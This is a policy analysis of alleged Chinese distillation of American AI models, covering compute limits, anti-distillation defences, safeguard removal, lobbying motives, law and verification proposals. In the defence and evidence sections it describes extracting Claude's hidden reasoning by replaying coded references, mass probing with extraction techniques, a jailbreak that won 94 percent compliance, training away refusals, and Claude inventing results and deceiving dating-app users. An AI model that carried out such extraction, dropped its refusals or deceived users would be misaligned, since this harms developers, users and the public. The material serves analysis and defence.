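The expected loss of computing power is a separate problem. The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to a model due that month. Reuters' source thought the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing power. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

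According to these accounts, chips matter more than extraction, at least to Moonshot, which rents computing abroad to train its models. Z.ai has started running part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. But the evidence is weak on both sides, because the figure for Moonshot is a worst-case forecast and people close to a company have reason to stress how much a new rule will hurt it.

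The two effects also can't simply be added together. Lambert points out that a laboratory with more money than chips can buy answers from an API and in effect use someone else's hardware. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, also discusses extraction as part of China's response to a shortage of computing power. A laboratory that loses access to Claude must use more of its own chips to generate and check data, and one that loses chips has more reason to extract.

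### How well technical defences hold

The slowdown is somewhat surprising, because academic researchers in 2026 were pessimistic about defences that change what a model writes. Libon and colleagues studied a method called antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards wording that makes its answers worse as training data. In the original tests, it cut the accuracy of the student, the model trained on those answers, by about 40 percent, but it also cut the accuracy of the teacher, the model that wrote them, by 20 percent, a loss few paying customers would accept. Libon and colleagues found that even simple clean-up of the collected text restored much of the student's lost accuracy.

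They conclude that a defence can be judged only against a particular kind of distiller. Whether it works depends on how many requests the distiller can send, how many different prompts it has and which features the API offers. A regulator who certifies a defence tested only against a careless distiller could discourage a company from building a better one.

Researchers usually test a student right after distillation, but a serious competitor would then train it further with reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues did this, students trained on mildly or moderately altered answers almost caught up with those trained on normal ones. Only the heaviest alteration had a lasting effect, and it lowered the teacher's own score by 86 percent. The team also found that hiding the full reasoning and showing a summary gives much less protection than it seems to once the student has had further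 training.

This weakens the case for the US agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Reinforcement learning may well undo the effect of a change subtle enough that honest customers don't mind it. The experiments used small models and school mathematics, so they don't prove that the same would happen to a flagship model learning long programming tasks, where reinforcement learning costs far more.

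Defences that limit who can collect a model's answers, and how many, look more promising. Measures such as Anthropic's removal of whole groups of linked accounts slow a distiller down and raise its costs, even if it eventually gets the answers it wants. This would explain how safeguards could delay a release without making the finished model much worse.

These defences sometimes fail. According to Anthropic, one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta also suggests that one company's good defences partly shift the problem to its competitors. If Lambert is right that the best teacher is often not the strongest model, Moonshot may lose little by switching.

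### Whether extraction removes safeguards

In February Anthropic warned that illicit distillation could spread dangerous capabilities with many protections "stripped out entirely". *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, says more cautiously that distillers may copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

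The Forum's wording describes the process better. Moonshot starts from a base model that it trained itself. Base models have hardly any safeguards and will continue almost any text. Training this one on Claude's answers to coding questions doesn't remove Claude's safeguards, because the model never had them. The safety of the finished Kimi model therefore depends on the safeguards Moonshot chooses to add.

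If a model has already been trained to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tuning it on extracted material can weaken those refusals, even when the material is harmless. The developer can repair the damage with more safety training before release.

Government tests confirm that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. The British and American government testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was less capable than the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated attack, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11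 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the evaluation can't show how much more willing K3 is than Claude to help a hacker. CAISI had made a more direct comparison in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

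Neither evaluation examined the developers' training data, so neither can show whether extraction was the cause. A fair test would compare models from the same laboratory trained with and without extracted data, or compare Chinese models with open-weight models from developers nobody accuses of extraction. If those open-weight models were just as easy to misuse, Anthropic's explanation would look doubtful.

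Extraction may still make the lack of safeguards more dangerous by making the model more capable. A model that refuses nothing does more damage if it is also good at hacking. Experiments on open models support Anthropic's claim that even harmless answers from a well-protected model can increase the dangerous abilities of a model trained on them, though by less than harmful answers would.

Open weights create a further risk regardless of what a model was trained on, because anyone who downloads K3 can train away its refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Stopping extraction might lengthen that window, but it would not make K3 refuse dangerous requests. Moonshot would have to train K3 to refuse them and, on the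 version it hosts itself, block them as Anthropic does.

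## Whom the disclosures serve

In its letter to two senators about Alibaba, Anthropic warned of a weakness in American controls and asked them to penalise a competitor. Most of the disclosures combine a warning with a request that would benefit the company making it. The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists what happened next, whether or not the disclosure caused it.

| Report | Recipient | What outsiders could check | What the reporter asked for | Reporter's stake | What followed |
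|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Chinese hackers, November 2025 | Authorities and some targets, then the public | No technical indicators | Better safeguards, more sharing of information | Mixed: Claude looked powerful, but its safeguards had failed | A House hearing in December |
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, February 2026 | House committee on China | Almost nothing | Norms and best practices for defences | Gain: it explained a cheap rival's success | The committee's chairman treated R1 as a copy |
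| Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | The public | Totals, kinds of evidence, one sample prompt | "Rapid, coordinated action"; it also defended chip controls | Gain: it discredited three rivals | White House memo and House bill in April |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June 2026 | Two senators and White House officials | Totals, once reporters had the letter | Penalties, chip controls, antitrust guidance | Gain: it discredited a large rival | No penalty for extraction by early December |
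| Amazon on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic and, reportedly, the Treasury Secretary | Nothing from Amazon; Anthropic later described its own tests | Unknown | Loss: Amazon part-owns Anthropic and sells Claude | An export order the next day |
| Anthropic's misuse report, September 2026 | The public | Domains, addresses and malware names in some misuse cases, none for extraction | Shared defences | Mixed: it discredited rivals and admitted failures | Chinese press coverage of leaked user data |
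| NSA, CISA and FBI on six companies, September 2026 | The public | Lists of models, some of which conflict with release dates | Sharing of information, altered answers for suspects | No commercial stake, but support for existing policy | Chinese threats of countermeasures; use in a House report |

The extraction claims were the hardest for outsiders to check, and the companies reporting them had the most to gain. But the government acted fastest and most harshly on Amazon's unpublished finding, which the company had a financial reason to keep quiet. Officials seem to have responded more to how dangerous they thought a model was than to the quality of the evidence. If the extraction complaints were meant to get competitors punished, they had largely failed by December 2026, although they had strongly influenced how Congress and the White House talked about Chinese AI.

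### What the public gains

People harmed with Claude's help cannot see Anthropic's logs, and neither can the police, other developers or Congress. A case in Anthropic's September report shows how much they can gain from a good disclosure. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 characters powered by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic published the apps' names and some of the domains and addresses behind them, gave Apple and Google details of the publishers, and notified the other AI developers whose models the studio was using. Apple could then inspect the apps itself without having to trust Anthropic.

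Disclosing extraction can also inform people whose data was used. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to make training data. The conversations included contact details and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages, who had hardly any other way of finding out. Other developers can search their own traffic for the techniques Anthropic describes. Legislators learned that chip controls did not stop a Chinese company from querying an American model, but they still had to decide whether more chip controls made sense.

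### What the companies gain

Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls before it complained publicly about extraction. congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, a page based on lobbying filings up to January 2026, lists export controls and the GAIN AI Act among the subjects Anthropic has lobbied on. That bill would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Anthropic needs a lot of computing power, so it could have benefited from the bill even if no Chinese laboratory had ever used Claude.

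Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent more than in the first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's main subjects that quarter, and reports that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Federal filings do not show how much a company spends on each subject. The quarter included the weeks when Anthropic was trying to get Commerce to lift the department's order on Fable, so some of its lobbying on export controls was probably about the controls on Anthropic itself.

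OpenAI's lobbying was less focused on chips. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure with lawmakers early in the year. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, however, OpenAI asked for export rules that favoured friendly countries and shut out China. Nvidia and AMD, which have the opposite interest, also lobbied on export controls. Nvidia can sell more chips if Washington lets it sell to China or if Americans run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware.

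The Chinese companies threaten Anthropic and OpenAI mainly on price. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model in April 2026, according to *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University in Shanghai. That was about a seventh of Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6. Gordon (2026) noted that Moonshot released Kimi K3 just as businesses around the world were questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If customers come to see the cheaper Chinese models as stolen or unsafe, or expect the government to restrict them, some will keep paying for Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

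Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. A report of extraction can reassure investors that Chinese companies did not catch up on their own, but it also shows them that a competitor with enough false accounts can obtain part of what Anthropic spends billions of dollars to develop. Osmonbekov raised this doubt in June by asking how defensible Anthropic's lead was.

Anthropic's spoken claims have gone further than its written ones. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That would mean extraction had halved the lead, a much more specific claim than any in Anthropic's two main reports on extraction. Chhabra also said Anthropic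 was closing accounts that facilitated distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", though it had attributed only about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba over more than six weeks. Perhaps most of the millions were unused accounts that resellers had registered in advance. Legislators, who were preparing new chip restrictions at the time, would have had no way of knowing what the number meant.

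### The copyright objection

Anthropic's February post got little sympathy online. Critics asked why a company that had taken others' work without permission should expect protection for its own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over copies it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

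American developers reply that training on published text is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. They argue that a model trained on a novel learns general patterns of language and does not replace the novel, whereas a distiller wants a substitute for the model it copies. Anthropic also defines illicit distillation as covert, industrial in scale and typically enabled by fraud, which would exclude most ordinary use of published text. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but let the authors' claims over pirated copies go ahead.

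The reply is decent for the books Anthropic bought but weak for those it pirated, since it could have bought those too. The Chinese laboratories at least paid for many of Claude's answers, although the proxy services also used stolen cards. Writers can add that a language model does compete with them when it produces the kind of text they sell.

OpenAI has the more awkward record on China, because it has used competition with China both to defend its own copying and to condemn DeepSeek's. In its March 2025 proposals, it told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data while American companies could not rely on fair use. A year later, it complained to Congress that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs.

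The authors sued Anthropic, so the company could see their evidence and contest it before a judge. Anthropic and OpenAI instead took their complaints about extraction to the public, Congress and the White House, where the Chinese companies had no right to see the evidence. That difference is a better reason to criticise the American companies than hypocrisy, because it affects whether anyone can find out who is right.

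### How the law treats a model's answers

Fudan University notes that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. American law offers some possible claims, but none covers everything the Chinese companies allegedly did.

**Contract.** A customer who accepts Anthropic's terms and then trains a competing model on Claude's answers has broken the contract, but the cap on liability in those terms could keep the damages small. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba letter averaged 2,000 tokens of output (a guess), they would have cost

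$$28.8\text{ million} \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1\text{ million}} = \$1.44\text{ million}$$

at the list price for Opus, plus a charge for the prompts. A court might refuse to apply the cap to a customer who used a false identity. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so Anthropic would struggle to use it against SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors.

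Copyright law can also override a contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against the social network X, which had tried to use its terms to stop a company from copying posts that X did not own. A developer could face the same argument if it tries to control answers that no one holds copyright in. Other courts have been more willing to enforce terms like X's.

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a work generated by a machine alone does not qualify, so most of Claude's answers probably have no copyright. If an answer includes a customer's own writing, the customer would own the rights, because Anthropic's terms assign outputs to its customers.

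The closest ruling in the developers' favour, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, involved text written by people. In February 2025, the court decided that Ross could not rely on fair use for training a legal search tool on summaries written by a competitor's editors. The competition between the two products counted against Ross. Anthropic could point to the same kind of competition only if it owned a copyright in Claude's answers.

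A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Answers sold to millions of customers are hard to describe as secret. In 2020, however, a federal appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* that a competitor could misappropriate a database by using a bot to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A developer could similarly argue that millions of systematic queries take something no ordinary customer gets.

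The trade secret argument is stronger for hidden reasoning. Anthropic clearly tried to keep Claude's reasoning traces secret, since the API returns a coded reference in place of each trace. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text. American law allows reverse engineering, the study of a product to learn how it works, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A court would have to decide whether a customer using a false identity was reverse engineering or deceiving its supplier.

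Using forged identities and stolen payment cards can be a crime regardless of what the customer does with the answers. Fedasiuk proposes penalising this fraud rather than distillation, which would therefore avoid most of the unsettled questions about ownership. But the proposal would not cover a laboratory that bought transcripts without knowing how the seller had obtained them.

### Views from China, open-model advocates and security hawks

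An essay from Fudan University argues that distillation is an accepted technique, and that American companies call it theft to protect their "competitive moat". In its account, a company that spends billions of dollars training a model earns less on that investment if a rival can approximate the model cheaply, so it asks the state to step in. The essay also argues that Chinese models owe their strength to original work on architecture and efficiency, which nobody can copy from another model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar case in September, calling distillation a common way for models "to learn from one another" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

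The point about architecture is right as far as it goes, since Claude's answers do not reveal how DeepSeek could make a model cheaper to run. But the essay's main recent example of American companies doing the same thing is a poor one. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released for others to use, so it did not need false accounts to get it. Stanford's Alpaca, an older example in the essay, is closer because its researchers trained it on OpenAI's outputs. They restricted it to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models.

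The essay also predicts that American measures could cause "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data" and raise costs late in training. The measures could hardly cause a shortage if Chinese developers made little use of American outputs, so this is a useful concession from a source with no interest in helping Anthropic. The essay predicts that the shortage will be temporary and will push Chinese developers to innovate more themselves.

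Advocates of open models worry more about what the US government will do than about which developers copied others. *In Defense of Open Models* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, describes open weights and open tools for further training as the foundation for more abundant AI development. According to Fedasiuk, the investor Bill Gurley argued that treating open models as a danger that requires licensing goes against free-market principles. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one of Arena's coding rankings.

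That result suggests K3 is not just a copy, since copies do not normally beat the original. But Moonshot could have combined answers from several American models with its own reinforcement learning, so the result does not rule out a contribution from extraction. The advocates have a stronger argument when they say that a developer's misconduct is a poor reason to stop American companies from running a model they have already downloaded. A ban would hurt those companies more than it would hurt Moonshot, which may earn nothing from them.

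Security hawks think the other two groups underestimate the consequences. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said it had long been clear that theft was "part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese AI models", as quoted by Just Security. The same publication's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a "distillation cascade", in which a few laboratories extract capabilities, other Chinese developers pick them up from open-weight releases and published methods, and the military eventually benefits. The article argues that only the government can make extraction too risky to be worthwhile, because these few laboratories gain a lot and risk very little.

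The cascade is plausible, but it weakens the case for penalties as much as it strengthens it. Once Moonshot has released a model, sanctions on Moonshot will not remove it from the computers of other Chinese laboratories. Defences that stop the extraction earlier would do more to prevent this spread. The case for severe sanctions also depends partly on how central distillation is to any particular laboratory, which the article acknowledges the public record does not show.

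### How to judge a self-interested report

A company's interest in a report matters because the company might have made the same report if it were false. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

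Suppose a reader thinks a company's accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that the company would publish it nine times in ten if it were true and three times in ten if it were false. Publication then raises the odds that the accusation is true to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If the company would publish a false version only one time in twenty, because others could easily expose it or because it would embarrass the company, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an interested party can still provide good evidence, and that its claims are stronger evidence when it would be less likely to make them up.

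**Indicators that others can use.** Anthropic's September report published the dating apps' domains, but no domain, address or account name for any of the seven laboratories it accused of distillation. Anthropic had some reason to withhold these, since a laboratory that learns how its accounts were traced can change its methods. But that reason applies less to some details. For example, Anthropic did not name the shell company through which it said MiniMax ran a proxy service. With the name, journalists could have looked for the company's owners in a corporate register, and customers could have stopped sending it their conversations.

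Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' capabilities. These reports support one another because each company has its own logs, but the companies share an interest in the outcome. Evidence that extraction happens also does not establish who did it or how much they took.

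Small differences between the US agencies' account and Anthropic's make it less likely that the agencies simply copied Anthropic's findings. In September the agencies named StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime, while Anthropic named those two but not StepFun. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to build K3. Anthropic wrote the same week that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only case in which it discusses Fable is Z.ai's. The most natural reading is that Anthropic did not confirm that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Either the government had another source, or it was wrong about Fable. The accusation against Moonshot, the most famous of the summer, therefore has less support than it seemed to have.

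In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled American models to make K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. The accusation would have suited OpenAI, and the Treasury Secretary had just said that sanctions could follow within weeks. OpenAI did not accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation until 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The delay suggests that OpenAI was not willing to make the charge whenever it was convenient. It may have been investigating, or it may just have wanted the government to go first.

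Neither Anthropic's list of seven companies nor the agencies' list of six includes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Accusers who wanted to discredit Chinese competitors regardless of the evidence would probably have included one of the largest. ByteDance's absence also suggests that Chhabra was too quick to say that "virtually all" of China's leading laboratories were distilling.

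Some of Anthropic's disclosures work against its own interests. It admitted that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded, which does not help it sell a secure product. It also reviewed 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions, and reported that most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science. A company that wanted only to frighten legislators would have left that out. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for extraction, such as how many of the accounts it first suspected belonged to innocent users.

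A company's admission is good evidence only on the point it concerns. Anthropic conceded that Claude invented some results in the 2025 espionage campaign, which makes its account of Claude's performance more credible but does not support its claim that the Chinese state was responsible. Some apparent admissions also help a company commercially. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic was admitting that a Chinese competitor had matched one of its best products, but it was also giving officials a reason to fear that competitor.

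Anthropic's October update on its defences went against its lobbying more clearly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports early results in which the new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that distilled capabilities may not hold up as detection improves. If Anthropic's results last, developers can solve much of the problem themselves, and extraction becomes a weaker reason for restricting chips. But Anthropic measured its own success, and it cannot count data that distillers obtain undetected.

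### Proposals for outside verification

The assessment in the House model theft bill is the most developed proposal, although it would depend on what the companies chose to hand over. Just Security supports it partly because it would produce findings on how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's models.

An auditor could check a complaint without publishing anyone's conversations. Suppose Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drew a random sample of 400 from the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and judged whether each looked like the collection of training data or ordinary work. It could then estimate the share of each to within about five percentage points:

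$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{400}}\approx 0.049$$

A few experts could read 400 exchanges in a couple of weeks. The auditor would have to draw the sample itself, because a company could choose 400 suspicious examples. The auditor would also have to examine the links between accounts, since some exchanges look innocent until they are compared with thousands of similar ones. Finding out whether Alibaba was the customer would take other evidence, such as payment records or information from the cloud companies that hosted some of the accounts.

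If developers shared more information, one company could test another's conclusions. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the US antitrust agencies for guidance that would make such sharing safer. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for a centre where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI. Such a centre would be good at catching proxy networks, but it would not be a neutral judge of the companies' complaints, since its main members would be the companies making them.

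Researchers can test open-weight models without relying on anyone's logs. A developer can use a secret key to make its model slightly prefer certain words, a technique called watermarking. A student model trained on enough of its answers may pick up the same preference, and anyone with the key can look for it in the published weights. If officials released the method and results behind Bessent's July statement about watermarks in Chinese models, researchers in any country could repeat the test. A positive result would show that text from an American model had entered the training data, but not how it got there.

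A lawsuit would test the evidence most thoroughly. Each side could demand documents and question the other's witnesses, and a judge could keep commercial secrets confidential. But Anthropic would have to expose its detection methods to a competitor's lawyers, and a Chinese company might ignore the case or say that Chinese law prevented it from handing over records. An independent auditor with access to both sides would avoid some of these problems. The accused companies could propose one and offer to open their training data to it. An innocent company would risk little by doing so, and the offer would press Anthropic and OpenAI to open their logs as well.
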